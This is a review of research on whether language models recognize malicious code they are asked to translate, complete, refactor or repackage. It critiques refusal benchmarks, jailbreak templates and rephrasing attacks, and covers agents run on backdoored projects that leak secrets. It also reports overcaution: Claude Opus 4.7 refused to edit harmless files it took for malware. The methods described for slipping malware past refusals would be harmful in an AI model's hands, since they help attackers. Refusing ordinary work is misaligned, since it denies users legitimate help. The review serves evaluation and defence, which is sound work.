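# Do Language Models Recognize Harmful Code They Are Asked to Transform?

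## Code transformation and what it means to recognize harm

Large language models are trained to predict text, including source code. Software developers use them to write new programs and, very often, to change existing ones. A developer may paste in one function or give a coding agent (a model that can read files, run commands and edit a project by itself) access to a whole codebase. The code the user supplies is the artifact, and a request to translate, refactor, complete, rename or repackage it is a transformation request. Companies train most of these models to decline requests that would help someone do harm. When the artifact was written to damage other people's computers, it matters whether the model works out what the code does and whether that changes its reply.

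### The transformation tasks

Translation rewrites a program in a different programming language and should preserve its behavior. Developers do this to modernize old systems, gain speed or bring scattered codebases together, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The main difficulty, according to the survey, is that a translation can be valid in the new language and still behave differently. Translation jobs have become very large. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, describes moving the software behind GitHub's coding agent to 800,000 lines of Rust. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote a first version of the core of a heavily used live service in about a week. An Anthropic guide to such migrations recommends treating the old code as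 the specification. In one of its examples, an engineer ran both programs through the same scenarios and counted any difference in behavior as a bug.

Refactoring reorganizes code to make it easier to read or maintain without changing its observable behavior. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Refactoring*, examined 14,998 sets of changes that coding agents had made to open-source Java projects, and found that the agents explicitly set out to refactor in 26.1% of them. The most common single operation was renaming a variable. Renaming is semantics-preserving, which means the code runs exactly as before, but it alters the lexical cues, which are the information carried by names and comments rather than by the operations themselves.

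Completion fills in a missing part of an artifact. In *RMCBench* (Chen, Ning and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well models resist requests for malicious code, the part can be a single token (a word or piece of a word), a line, a function or an entire class. Repackaging wraps an existing project so that other software can call it as a tool. Agents now do this for themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that search public sites such as GitHub for useful code and add it to their own set of tools, and warns that the added code may contain a backdoor that leaks data.

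All four tasks differ from writing code from a description. Someone who wants a new program has to explain what it should do, so a harmful purpose tends to leave some trace in the explanation, even if it is veiled. In a transformation request, as Chen and colleagues point out, the natural-language part names only the task, and the malicious information is in the code. The instruction may be identical to one that thousands of developers send every day, so a model that attended only to the instruction would have no basis for refusing. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues measured much lower refusal rates for supplied code than for described code.

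### Four questions inside one phrase

"Recognizing harm" runs together four questions that researchers have to test in different ways:

1. Does the model represent what the code does?
2. Does it represent that behavior as harmful?
3. Does it say so when someone asks?
4. Does it act on it when someone asks for something else?

Suppose a user gives a model ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, and asks the model to translate it into another programming language. The model does so without comment. It may have converted the code line by line without representing what the program does as a whole. It may have tracked the encryption without connecting it to extortion. Or it may have recognized the harm, and would have identified it if asked directly, but treated the request only as a translation task. The user receives the same file in every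 case, but the fix would depend on the cause. A model that cannot follow the code needs better comprehension, while one that follows the code and translates it anyway needs different training about when to stop.

Refusals are just as hard to read from outside. A model that declines may have followed the logic of the program, or may have reacted to one alarming variable name. And a reply without any harmful code in it need not be a refusal at all. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Harmfulness Testing for Code Large Language Models*, treat a transformation request as an instruction plus a program and the reply as code plus explanation, which gives four outcomes:

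| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful code produced | Lenient moderation: the user can still use the code | Worst case: the harm passes silently |
| No harmful code produced | Best case: the model stops and explains | The model simply failed at the task |

The grid is useful for any transformation request, but Tan and colleagues were concerned with offensive language. Their prompts asked models to put slurs and similar words into the names of harmless programs, and the models did so without giving a warning 65.93% of the time. *Think Before You Code* (2026) uses the same four outcomes for instructions to rename things offensively. The resulting programs do no harm when they run, so these rates do not measure whether a model recognizes harmful program behavior.

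*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides direct evidence that judging something harmful and refusing it are separate inside a model. The researchers recorded internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, at the end of the user's instruction and at the end of the full prompt. The activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful at the first point, and by whether the model went on to refuse at the second. The researchers took the difference between the harmful and harmless groups as a "harmfulness direction". When they pushed the activations along it while asking the model whether a harmless instruction could cause harm, the answer changed from no to yes. Pushing along the matching refusal direction generally left the answer at no, although the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests.

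"No" is a typical refusal word, so the second push might only have made that word more likely. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers accepted that the refusal direction may be shallow in roughly this sense. The flipped answers under the first push are harder to explain this way. However, the instructions were ordinary prose, so the experiment does not show how models handle a harmful artifact when the request is neutral.

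When helping with ordinary programming tasks, a model may not mention a problem that it could identify if asked. Sajadi, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Consider Security?*, tested Claude 3, GPT-4 and Llama 3 on 300 Stack Overflow questions, each containing insecure code. In one, the user wanted to remove stray characters from a file, but the script also disabled the check of a website's identity. All three models fixed the characters and none mentioned the check. Across the data sets, the models warned about the flaw in only 12.6% to 40% of cases. Adding a short instruction to address vulnerabilities helped somewhat on a sample of 50 questions. *How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code Agents* (2024) found something similar when models wrote the code themselves. They produced many flaws but could correct a good number of them when prompted. These models are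 old and the percentages should not be applied to current ones, but a model's silence during another task is still weak evidence that it could not have spotted the problem.

### Behavior, intent and harm

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark from Meta, gives the example of a script that encrypts a home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files. Someone might run it on a laptop to protect private papers, or a criminal group might run it on somebody else's computer and demand money. In both cases the code's behavior, what it does when it runs, is to make files unreadable to anyone without the key. The intent, the purpose of whoever wrote the code or wants it transformed, is different. Whether anyone is harmed depends on whose files they are, who holds the key and whether the owner agreed, and a short script may contain none of this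 information. Code whose behavior serves both legitimate and harmful purposes is called dual-use.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that "code alone is not inherently malicious or benign", so they built their misuse tests from requests for help with cyberattacks. However, programs differ greatly in how much their behavior reveals about intent. The conclusion seems right for a short encryption script, but it is less convincing for a complete project that also sends the key to a stranger and displays a demand for payment, since such a project has little innocent use beyond study.

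A model can thus describe the encryption script perfectly and still have good reason not to call it harmful. The wording of the request may be its only evidence of purpose, and wording can be legitimate evidence. Bhatt and colleagues' results fit this. Models declined most often when the request concerned hiding on a compromised machine or running an attacker's code there, and helped more readily with finding and surveying machines on a network, where the purpose is more ambiguous.

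### Malicious code and vulnerable code

Malicious code is written to cause harm, while vulnerable code has a flaw, usually accidental, that others could exploit. The disabled website check in the Stack Overflow question is a vulnerability introduced without harmful intent. Young and Moody (2026) reviewed thirteen collections of test prompts in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* and complain that the literature on "code security" routinely mixes the two. A refusal test checks whether a model declines to produce malicious software, while a vulnerability test checks whether the code it writes for an ordinary request contains exploitable bugs. Bhatt and colleagues ran both kinds of test and reported the results separately. The seven models they tested suggested vulnerable code in 30% of cases on average and complied with 53% of requests for help with cyberattacks.

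The distinction between vulnerable and malicious code matters because much of the evidence about what models represent internally comes from vulnerable code. Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict one property from a model's activations, and that property is often whether a piece of code is secure. Many security flaws are local. Bhatt and colleagues could detect 50 kinds of insecure practice with 189 fixed rules, most of them patterns that can be found without running the code. Malicious code may contain no such flaws. Each line of a ransomware program may be competent and ordinary, and the harm lies in what the lines do together and to whom. A probe that separates insecure from secure code therefore shows that the activations hold some security information, but showing that they also represent a harmful purpose would take a further experiment.

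### Refusal rates and their companions

The refusal rate is the share of test requests that a model declines. A false refusal is a refusal of a legitimate request. Imagine a test with 200 transformation requests, half of them for malicious artifacts and half for legitimate ones:

| | Declined | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious artifacts | 60 | 40 |
| 100 legitimate artifacts | 10 | 90 |

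The refusal rate on the malicious artifacts is 60%, and the false refusal rate is 10%. For 100 malicious and 100 benign artifacts, that means 60 correct refusals and 10 false ones. If we treat refusal as a detector of malicious code, its precision is the share of refusals that are correct, 60 of 70, or about 86%. Its recall is the share of malicious artifacts refused, 60 of 100. A benchmark with only malicious requests can measure only recall, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly.

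Precision also depends on how common malicious artifacts are. If the same model receives 1,000 requests, of which 10 are malicious, it will decline 6 of those 10 and 99 of the 990 legitimate ones. Its precision drops to 6 in 105, or under 6%. Most users of coding assistants presumably have ordinary work to do, so developers have a strong reason to care about false refusals.

To measure compliance, Bhatt and colleagues first searched each reply for typical refusal phrases. If they found none, they had one language model explain what the reply would mean for an attack and a second judge whether it would help. In a manual check of 465 replies, this procedure identified helpful ones with 94% precision and 84% recall. It missed more helpful replies than it wrongly labeled as helpful, so if those figures hold for all replies, the true compliance rate was nearer 59% than the reported 53%.

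Refusal rates from different benchmarks are not comparable, as Young and Moody argue. The thirteen prompt collections range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, cover different categories of malware, and define refusal differently. Some also mix requests for working code with requests for explanations, which models treat differently. None reports a standard measure of agreement between judges on its refusal labels. Comparisons within one study, with the same models and the same scoring, are more reliable.

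### How safety training teaches refusal

After pretraining, a language model continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to refuse. To add one, developers define ethical standards and then train the model on data that reflect them, as Chen and colleagues outline. Typically, the data pair harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, and a further stage rewards replies that human or automated raters prefer. Each step adjusts the model's parameters to make refusal more likely for requests that resemble the harmful examples. Developers don't specify what counts as resemblance, so the model may pick up on the code's behavior, the phrasing of the request, or anything else that separates the two groups of examples.

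Training aimed at malicious code raises refusal rates. Young and Moody describe MOCHA, a collection used to train models on 10,084 prompts. Rejection rates improved by up to 36% on MOCHA's own test and up to 32.4% on other benchmarks, and the models kept their coding ability. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) suggests that false refusals, the usual worry with such training, can be reduced. It tests a defense for models whose training data include harmful code. Across five models, the average false refusal rate fell from 10.52% to 2.73%, compliance with harmful requests also fell, and the average score on a standard coding test rose from 41.95% to 48.41%.

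## Refusal rates for described code and supplied code

Chen and colleagues point out that the public data sets developers use for safety training contain almost no malicious code. The refusals that models learn from this data may therefore not carry over to harmful code. Their benchmark, RMCBench, includes prompts that describe a malicious program for the model to write and prompts that supply part or all of one for the model to complete or translate. On average, eleven models refused 40.36% of the requests for described code and 11.52% of the requests about supplied code.

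All eleven models are now old, so the percentages don't describe current models. The benchmark is still worth examining closely because few others cover transformation requests. Of the thirteen prompt collections that Young and Moody reviewed, only RMCBench, RedCode and JAWS-Bench give models existing code to work on.

### How RMCBench works

Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for "malware" and "malicious code" and kept the 392 repositories with at least 200 stars, a rough measure of popularity. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize what the code did. Two of the authors then edited the summaries by hand, removing irrelevant ones, tightening the wording and merging duplicates, which left 182 descriptions. The team also listed 83 malicious keywords, which were either names for types of malware, such as "virus", or words for harmful actions, such as "attack". Eighty of the descriptions contained a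 keyword and 102 did not.

They made another 100 prompts by combining descriptions without a keyword with jailbreak templates, which are ready-made texts meant to get a model to break its rules. They picked the 100 at random from 7,956 possible pairings.

For supplied code, they kept only the 91 source files that contained the whole malicious function and did not depend on outside libraries. They turned each file into a translation request, from Python into JavaScript or from any other language into Python. For most of the completion requests, they cut a piece out of a file, marked the gap and added a comment explaining what the missing code did. The gaps averaged 3.8 lines, and the longest was 17. Another 20 completion prompts supplied little more than a function's signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. The full set had 282 prompts for described code and 191 for supplied code,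 covering eleven types of malicious code and nine programming languages.

The models were ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4 and nine open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Each answered every prompt once, which produced 5,203 replies. GPT-4 then labeled each reply good, bad or unclear. A reply was good if the model declined the malicious part, even if it offered something harmless instead. It was bad if the model did what the prompt asked or explained how to do it. Empty, garbled and off-topic replies were labeled unclear. The refusal rate is the share of all replies labeled good.

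RMCBench has no separate label for what Tan and colleagues call lenient moderation, in which a model translates the malware and warns the user. It counts such a reply as bad, so a low refusal rate does not mean that models failed to recognize the harm.

Two of the authors checked GPT-4's labels by hand on 269 randomly chosen replies:

| Label given by hand | GPT-4: good | GPT-4: bad | GPT-4: unclear |
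|---|---|---|---|
| Good (60) | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad (171) | 3 | 168 | 0 |
| Unclear (38) | 2 | 27 | 9 |

GPT-4 found every real refusal and wrongly added five, so the published refusal rates are probably a little too high. It was much worse at spotting useless replies. It labeled 27 of the 38 unclear replies as bad, often because they contained meaningless fragments of malicious code. The two sets of labels match in 237 of 269 cases, or 88%. Chen and colleagues report 96.2%, which comes from weighting the accuracy for each label by how often GPT-4 used that label. GPT-4 rarely used "unclear", so its errors on unclear replies barely affect the average. On whether a reply was a refusal, the labels agree in 98% of cases. The refusal rates therefore look sound, but the compliance rates include a fair number of unusable replies.

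### What the eleven models refused

| Request | Prompts | Average refusal rate | ChatGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description with a malicious keyword | 80 | 60.80% | 75.00% |
| Description without a keyword | 102 | 28.43% | 35.29% |
| Description without a keyword, plus a jailbreak template | 100 | 36.18% | 56.00% |
| Completion of supplied code | 100 | 15.36% | 13.00% |
| Translation of supplied code | 91 | 7.29% | 4.40% |

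ChatGPT-4 refused 60 of the 80 descriptions that contained a keyword and 36 of the 102 that did not. When given the code itself, it refused 13 of 100 completions and 4 of 91 translations. It was a capable model for its time and had some tendency to refuse malware requests, so a lack of safety training alone does not explain why it rarely refused to translate. Results from some smaller models are less informative. Tulu-2-13B refused only 6.25% of the keyword descriptions, so its refusal rate could not drop much further when it was given code.

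All eleven models refused descriptions with keywords more often than descriptions without them, and all eleven refused described code more often than supplied code overall. The gap between described and supplied code varied widely. CodeLlama-13B's refusal rate fell from 48.58% for described code to 4.19% for supplied code, while MPT-7B's fell only from 44.33% to 33.51%.

Part of the gap between described and supplied code comes from the keyword prompts. On average, models refused 15.36% of completion requests and 28.43% of descriptions with no keyword and no jailbreak template. Three of the eleven models, Llama-3-8B, MPT-7B and Vicuna-7B, refused completion more often than these descriptions. This is a problem for any simple rule that models stop applying safety constraints when the input is code. The rule fits translation better, although Zephyr-7B refused translations slightly more often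 than keyword-free descriptions.

CodeLlama-13B and Llama-2-13B, a general model from the family CodeLlama was built on, refused keyword descriptions at fairly similar rates, 78.75% and 88.75%. Without keywords, CodeLlama refused 18.63% and Llama 2 refused 69.61%. CodeLlama seems to have lost much of the response to descriptions of harmful behavior while keeping most of the response to alarming words. However, the two models' training differed in several ways, so specialization in code may not be the cause.

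### Different prompts and different programs

The 80 prompts with keywords and the 102 without them describe different programs, so the drop in refusals from 60.80% to 28.43% may not be due only to the keywords. Some kinds of harm are hard to describe without a word such as "attack" or "destroy", and these may also be the most blatant kinds. If so, models would refuse the keyword group more often even if they paid attention only to behavior. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to removing keywords and illustrate the idea in their introduction with one request in two wordings, but the prompts they tested were not paired this way.

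The jailbreak prompts give better evidence than the keyword comparison that wording affects refusal. Their descriptions were selected at random from the same pool as those in the keyword-free prompts, so the requested programs should be similar on average, and any large difference in refusal should be due mostly to the added template. Refusal went up for six models and down for five. Llama-3-8B rose from 28.43% to 69.00%, ChatGPT-4 rose by about 21 points, and ChatGPT-3.5 fell from 22.55% to 4.00%. The templates were supposed to lower refusal, but for several models they seem to have worked as a warning sign.

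The described and supplied prompts also draw on different sets of programs. The descriptions came from the full set of repositories, while the supplied code came from 91 files that could stand on their own. Refusal varied with the type of program, and averaged over the models, it was only 13.99% for phishing. It also varied with the language of the supplied code, from 0% for Bash, a language for operating-system commands, to 15.82% for Python. Two sets with different mixtures of programs could therefore have different refusal rates for that reason alone.

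The requests also differ in how much help they ask for. Someone who wants a program written from a description may not have any malware yet, while someone who wants a translation already has a working copy, and someone who asks for four missing lines has nearly all of the code. A model or a person might reasonably treat the request for a new program as more serious. The scoring does not reflect this difference, since any completion counts as bad even if the added lines are harmless by themselves. The difference in help could account for some of the gap, but I would not expect it to fully explain a refusal rate of 4.40%, because a translation can make malware run on machines where it did not run before.

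Completion and translation are the most closely matched of the supplied-code tasks, because both use the same 91 samples. Models refused completion about twice as often as translation. In completion, the model has to write part of the malicious program, and a comment describes in plain language what that part does. Either could account for the extra refusals. Chen and colleagues don't describe removing names or comments from the artifacts, so the translation prompts presumably contained many lexical cues too. If so, alarming words inside an artifact had much less effect than alarming words in a request.

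Comprehension may not have been the main obstacle to refusal. ChatGPT-3.5 refused none of the 91 translation requests, yet its summaries of what malicious code did were good enough for Chen and colleagues to build a benchmark on. This is weak evidence, because they corrected the summaries and did not publish an error rate.

### The input-length table

Chen and colleagues also conclude that models refuse less as the input gets longer. Their evidence is a table of supplied-code prompts grouped by token count. For completion, the table shows 65.68% for prompts of up to 500 tokens, 24.26% for 500 to 1,000, and declining percentages after that, reaching zero above 2,500.

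The percentages show how refusals are distributed across prompt lengths. They cannot be refusal rates, because each row adds up to 100% and 65.68% is far above the overall refusal rate for completion, 15.36%. Of the 1,100 completion replies, 169 were refusals, and 111 of those (65.68%) were for prompts in the shortest band. If about two thirds of all the prompts were that short, the share would be about the same even if length made no difference.

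To recover a refusal rate, we also need to know what share of the prompts fell in each band:

*refusal rate in a band = overall refusal rate × (band's share of refusals ÷ band's share of prompts)*

Chen and colleagues give both the share of prompts and the share of refusals for two of the translation bands. Prompts of 1,500 to 2,000 tokens made up 12% of the data and 22.22% of the refusals, while prompts of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens made up 5% and 9.72%. Given the overall translation refusal rate of 7.29%, models refused about 13.5% of prompts in the first band and 14.2% in the second, nearly twice the overall rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that these bands may be anomalies due to chance, which may well be right, since they contain only about 11 and 5 prompts. Even so, the table gives no good reason to think that longer translation requests lowered refusal rates. For completion, we can't tell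 whether they did without the number of prompts in each band.

### RedCode and the opposite result

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *RedCode* that agents were less willing to carry out risky requests given as code than those given in words. In the larger of the benchmark's two parts, they asked agents to run risky operations on a computer. They wrote Python examples for 25 scenarios, such as deleting a system file, and expanded each scenario to 30 test cases. GPT-4 then wrote a short summary and a detailed description of each piece of code, and the researchers did the same for Bash versions of 20 scenarios. This gave 4,050 test cases in which the code and the text specify the same behavior. The agents worked in an isolated environment, and scripts checked what had happened to it, so a refusal could not be confused with a failed attempt.

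The matching makes this a better comparison of formats than RMCBench. Guo and colleagues report that agents rejected the text versions less often than the code versions, and detailed descriptions less often than short summaries. They state this about agents in general, but they break down the results by format for only one agent, GPT-4 running in ReAct, a framework in which the model writes a thought before each action. *CIBER* (2026), a security benchmark for agents that write and run code, also found more refusals for explicit code than for step-by-step descriptions.

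The two benchmarks ask for different things, which could explain much of the conflict between their results. In RedCode, the agent is supposed to run the code, so code that deletes a system file would immediately damage the machine where the agent is working. When the agent receives only a description, it must first write the program, and the dangerous operation may be less obvious when it decides whether to proceed. Guo and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In RMCBench, no code is run, and any damage would come later and to somebody else.

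The two benchmarks' descriptions also differ greatly. RMCBench's keyword descriptions name the harm, and models refused them at the highest rate. GPT-4 wrote RedCode's descriptions by restating what the code does, so they read more like programming instructions. They are closer to RMCBench's descriptions without keywords, which models also refused much less. Both results would make sense if refusal depended on how visible the harm was, whether the model received a description or code. However, neither benchmark gave models the same programs in both formats and asked them both to run and to translate the code, so this is only a plausible explanation.

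RedCode's overall rejection rates also need careful interpretation because nine of the 25 scenarios concern buggy code, such as a program with no default case for unexpected input. Such code is vulnerable in this report's terms, and running it is often normal. Agents rejected buggy code less often than operations on system files. Guo and colleagues treat this as a safety concern, but an agent that refused to run any imperfect program would be useless, so some of these low rates may be what users want.

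Some of the smaller comparisons in RedCode concern the effect of wording. RedCode put words such as "dangerous" and "malicious" into the addresses of some test websites, and the GPT-4 agent rejected requests to visit websites relatively often. It rejected them less often when the addresses were random characters, which removed the lexical cue but left the operation unchanged. Agents also rejected Python more often than Bash versions of the same scenarios. For some agents, a persuasive introduction to the code raised rejection, much as the jailbreak templates did for several models in RMCBench. Agents were most cautious about operations on system files, which suggests that they respond in part to what the code would do, but they may also be responding to the file names, which are lexical cues too.

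The smaller part of RedCode contains 160 prompts for malicious programs in eight categories. Each gives the model a function signature and a docstring, which is a description placed inside the code, and asks for the rest. The docstrings describe the malicious behavior openly. Guo and colleagues tested the models alone and then as agents that could revise their work after seeing feedback:

| Model | Refusal rate, alone | Refusal rate, as an agent |
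|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 98.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.5% | 30.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 61.9% | 56.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 19.4% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4 | 13.8% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 11.3% | 1.3% |

For most of the models, this supports the RMCBench result. GPT-4's refusal rate of 13.8% is close to ChatGPT-4's 13.00% in RMCBench's completion task, and it is hard to argue that the harm was hidden here. Guo and colleagues note that most of these models had refused malware requests written in ordinary prose in earlier benchmarks. But Claude Opus refused almost everything, so the format does not defeat safety training in every model, and an average over models hides this.

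GPT-3.5 is an exception, having refused 87.5% of these prompts but only 4% of the completions in RMCBench. The studies may have used different versions of the model, and the openly malicious docstrings may also have made a difference. JAWS-Bench (2025), which asks coding agents to complete partly written malicious programs, also found that they usually complied.

### Direct and indirect phrasing

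A cleaner way to study wording is to rephrase the request while keeping the requested behavior fixed. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) seems at first to do this. Its 1,260 prompts ask seven models from OpenAI and Google to run programs that use up a computer's processing time, memory or disk space. Some prompts are explicitly malicious ("direct"), and others give an innocent-sounding reason ("indirect"). Chua concludes that indirect prompts substantially weaken the models' defenses.

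The data do not support the conclusion that indirect phrasing weakened refusal. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.5% for GPT-4.1 to 7.1% for o4-mini, so there was very little refusal to weaken. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the conclusion, as it refused 13.3% of the direct prompts and 4.3% of the indirect ones. But o4-mini refused 7.4% of the indirect prompts and almost none of the direct ones. The two groups also use different tasks. The direct prompts cover 60 tasks, while the indirect prompts combine each of 60 other tasks with 20 cover stories. The label "direct" is also doubtful, since the published example is a heavy but ordinary computing job with no stated malicious purpose. Young and Moody repeat the conclusion in their review and say that indirect phrasing weakened refusal "across the board", which the o4-mini result contradicts.

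MalwareBench (2025) is more useful here because it rephrases each of its 320 requests for malicious code with eleven jailbreak methods, changing the wording but not the program requested. According to Young and Moody's summary, 29 models refused 60.93% of the plain requests on average and 39.92% of the rephrased ones. The 21-point difference is good evidence that wording matters. However, MalwareBench tests described code and deliberate attempts to get around refusals. Neither benchmark covers a developer who asks for an ordinary translation without disguising anything.

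### Refusing to explain and refusing to code

Young and Moody report that refusal rates also vary with the kind of output the user requests. Thirteen models specialized in code refused nearly all requests to explain harmful techniques, but refused matching requests for working code much less often. The difference for each model ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points. If the result holds up, it is odd from a safety point of view, because a working program is usually easier to misuse than an explanation.

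A model that declines to explain a type of malware has shown some sensitivity to the subject. If it then writes that malware on request, it probably did not comply because it failed to recognize the subject. Missing keywords would not explain the difference either, since both requests can name the malware openly. The kind of task seems to affect refusal separately, which would fit the low refusal rates for translation.

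The figures come from a study that Young and Moody had not published when they cited it, so readers cannot check the prompts, the matching or the scoring. The range is also too wide to reveal much about a typical model, with gaps from almost negligible to larger than the difference between RMCBench's keyword descriptions and its translations.

Young and Moody's two published data sets do not fill this gap. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) sorted prompts from four collections into requests for code and requests for knowledge, and explicitly left open whether models treat the two differently. *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026) extended the sorting to 6,675 prompts from eight collections. Five language models voted on what each prompt asked for, and put 4,748 in the code group and 1,923 in the knowledge group. Five other models had already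 judged 3,133 of the same prompts, and the two panels agreed on 94.45% of them. Models can evidently draw this distinction consistently, but the study did not test how any model responds to the prompts.

### Agreement about what counts as a refusal

Somebody has to decide whether a reply is a refusal, and borderline replies are common. A model might decline and then give a harmless version, or explain the dangerous part without writing it. One check is to have several judges label the same replies and measure how far they agree beyond what chance would produce. The usual statistic is kappa:

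*κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two judges, and Fleiss' kappa extends this to larger panels. Young and Moody found that Fleiss' kappa was missing from all thirteen collections.

They go further and write that no collection reports any agreement with human labelers, which overstates the problem. RMCBench's hand check compares GPT-4 with people on 269 replies, and the published counts give a Cohen's kappa of about 0.95 for whether a reply was a refusal and about 0.75 for all three labels. In MalwareBench, GPT-4o agreed with expert labels on about 80% of 300 replies, as Young and Moody's own review records. Neither benchmark shows how well people agree with one another. In RMCBench, two authors checked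 each other's work and published a single set of labels, so readers can't tell how often they disagreed.

Kappa can fall to around zero when nearly every item belongs to one group, because chance agreement is then so high. Suppose two judges each put 99% of prompts in the code group. By chance they would agree on 0.99² + 0.01², or 98.02%, of them. If they actually agree on 98%, kappa is slightly below zero, although they almost never differ. Young and Moody's *Code as a Weapon* reports a kappa of 0.767 over the whole set, which is usually considered substantial, but close to zero in four collections where almost every prompt asked for code, including RMCBench and RedCode. The judges' average agreement in those four ranged from 85% to 98.9%. Refusal labels would have the same problem for a model that refuses 1% of requests, so researchers should report plain agreement next to kappa.

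Even with better labels, rates from different collections would not be comparable, as GPT-3.5's results in RMCBench and RedCode illustrate. Nor would better labels allow RMCBench to measure false refusals, because it contains no legitimate requests. Llama-2-13B had the highest overall refusal rate, 48.84%, but we do not know how often it would have refused to translate a harmless network tool. *PurpCode* (2025), a project on training safer code models, measured false refusals using an existing set of 750 harmless prompts that resemble requests for cyberattacks and 589 short programming requests of its own. It scored the first set with a language model, reporting that this was more accurate than the original method of searching replies for typical refusal phrases. Both sets ask for new code, however, so they do not measure false refusals of transformation requests.

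### Refusals in 2026

No 2026 study appears to have repeated RMCBench's completion and translation tests on current models. The closest, *CIBER*, concerns running code. RMCBench's low refusal rates therefore don't show how often a current assistant would translate malware, and there is no basis for assuming that the rates have risen.

It has also become harder to tell whether a test measures refusals by the model or by the system around it. *MobileCybench* (2026) evaluates how well agents find vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, working in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, encountered refusals in 25.0% and 42.4% of runs, respectively. Every refusal was a standard error message from a block on the provider's side. None of the 276 runs with three other models in a different agent, OpenCode, contained a refusal. Because each model ran in only one of the two agents, the comparison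 cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the system around it. The agent still succeeded in 7 of the 42 Opus 5 runs with refusals.

Similar blocks can interfere with the scoring. In *Code as a Weapon*, Young and Moody accessed one of the five judges, an open model, through an outside service. The service returned a policy refusal for 123 of the 6,675 prompts, even though the judge only had to classify each prompt by type of request.

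Current models can also be overcautious with supplied code. In preliminary runs for *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks for agents, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated harmless files in its workspace as untrusted code that needed a malware audit, and refused to edit them.

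## Ordinary requests applied to harmful code

In most of the tests described so far, the person sending the request would have known what the code was for. But a developer can also give an agent malicious code by accident. For example, they might download a popular project without noticing that an attacker has changed one of its files, then ask an agent to repackage the project or run its tests. Nothing in the request hints at harm because the user doesn't intend any. The user is also the likely victim, so warning them matters more than refusing the request.

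### Repackaging infected projects

Shao and colleagues tested this with requests to repackage software. They took eight popular GitHub projects, including the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and snippets of harmful code from RedCode. A coding model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, checked whether a snippet could fit into a source file and, if so, rewrote the file to include it inconspicuously. After removing cases that could do no concrete damage, the researchers had 371 infected versions of the projects. They turned each version into a single long text and asked six models to package it as a tool for an agent. Another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, judged whether each model had noticed a problem.

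| Model | Projects rejected, of 371 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 27 | 7.28% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18 | 4.85% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10 | 2.70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 2.16% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 0.27% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1 | 0.27% |

The average failure rate across the six models in Shao and colleagues' study is about 97%. The rate of nearly 93% in their summary is for the best model.

The wording of the task probably contributed to these results. The models were instructed to rely mainly on the project's readme file, use the code only for reference, and reply only with structured data, though this included a field for explaining their reasoning. A developer asking for a tool would not usually steer the model away from the code like this. The snippets were also disguised, so the rates don't show how often models would overlook openly malicious code.

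Explicitly telling the models to assess the project's safety, and to refuse if it was unsafe, raised Qwen3-235B's rejection rate from 7.28% to 69.0% and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 2.70% to 68.5%. Qwen2.5-72B improved noticeably less. Shao and colleagues suggest that the instruction gets stronger models to use their existing ability to analyze code, but cannot make up for a lack of that ability.

The scoring makes the size of this improvement uncertain. The judge model answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the tool's designer had detected a security issue or included any security design, so a tool that merely checked its inputs could count as a rejection. The question did not identify the planted code, so a complaint about an unrelated weakness could also count. Such errors would, if anything, inflate the original rates, which were already close to zero. They are a bigger problem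 for the rates near 69%, because a model told to consider safety will probably mention it more often, whatever it finds.

The researchers found good agreement between model and human judges in two of their other experiments, but they report no such check for this one. They also included no projects without harmful code, so we don't know how often models given the safety instruction would refuse harmless requests.

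### Newer agents at work in infected projects

*Beyond the Payload* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured whether attacks on the user succeeded, as well as what the coding agent wrote. The researchers put code that steals data in 20 real open-source projects and gave Codex, running GPT-5.4, four everyday tasks: setting up the project, running its tests, fixing a reported bug and adding a requested feature. The first two are not transformation requests, but the user is just as unaware of the danger. They did 1,920 runs in isolated containers, with requests phrased in different ways. An attack succeeded if a dummy server received a secret planted in the container. GPT-4o read the transcripts to determine whether the agent had flagged the code, warned the user or refused.

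The secret leaked in 45.5% of runs when the task was to run the tests, 24.9% when it was to set up the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature, and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Zhu and colleagues report a 4.5-fold difference, but their highest and lowest rates differ by a factor of 5.3. Further runs used GPT-5.5, a different agent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Running the tests led to the most leaks in every combination, and Claude Code was consistently the most resistant.

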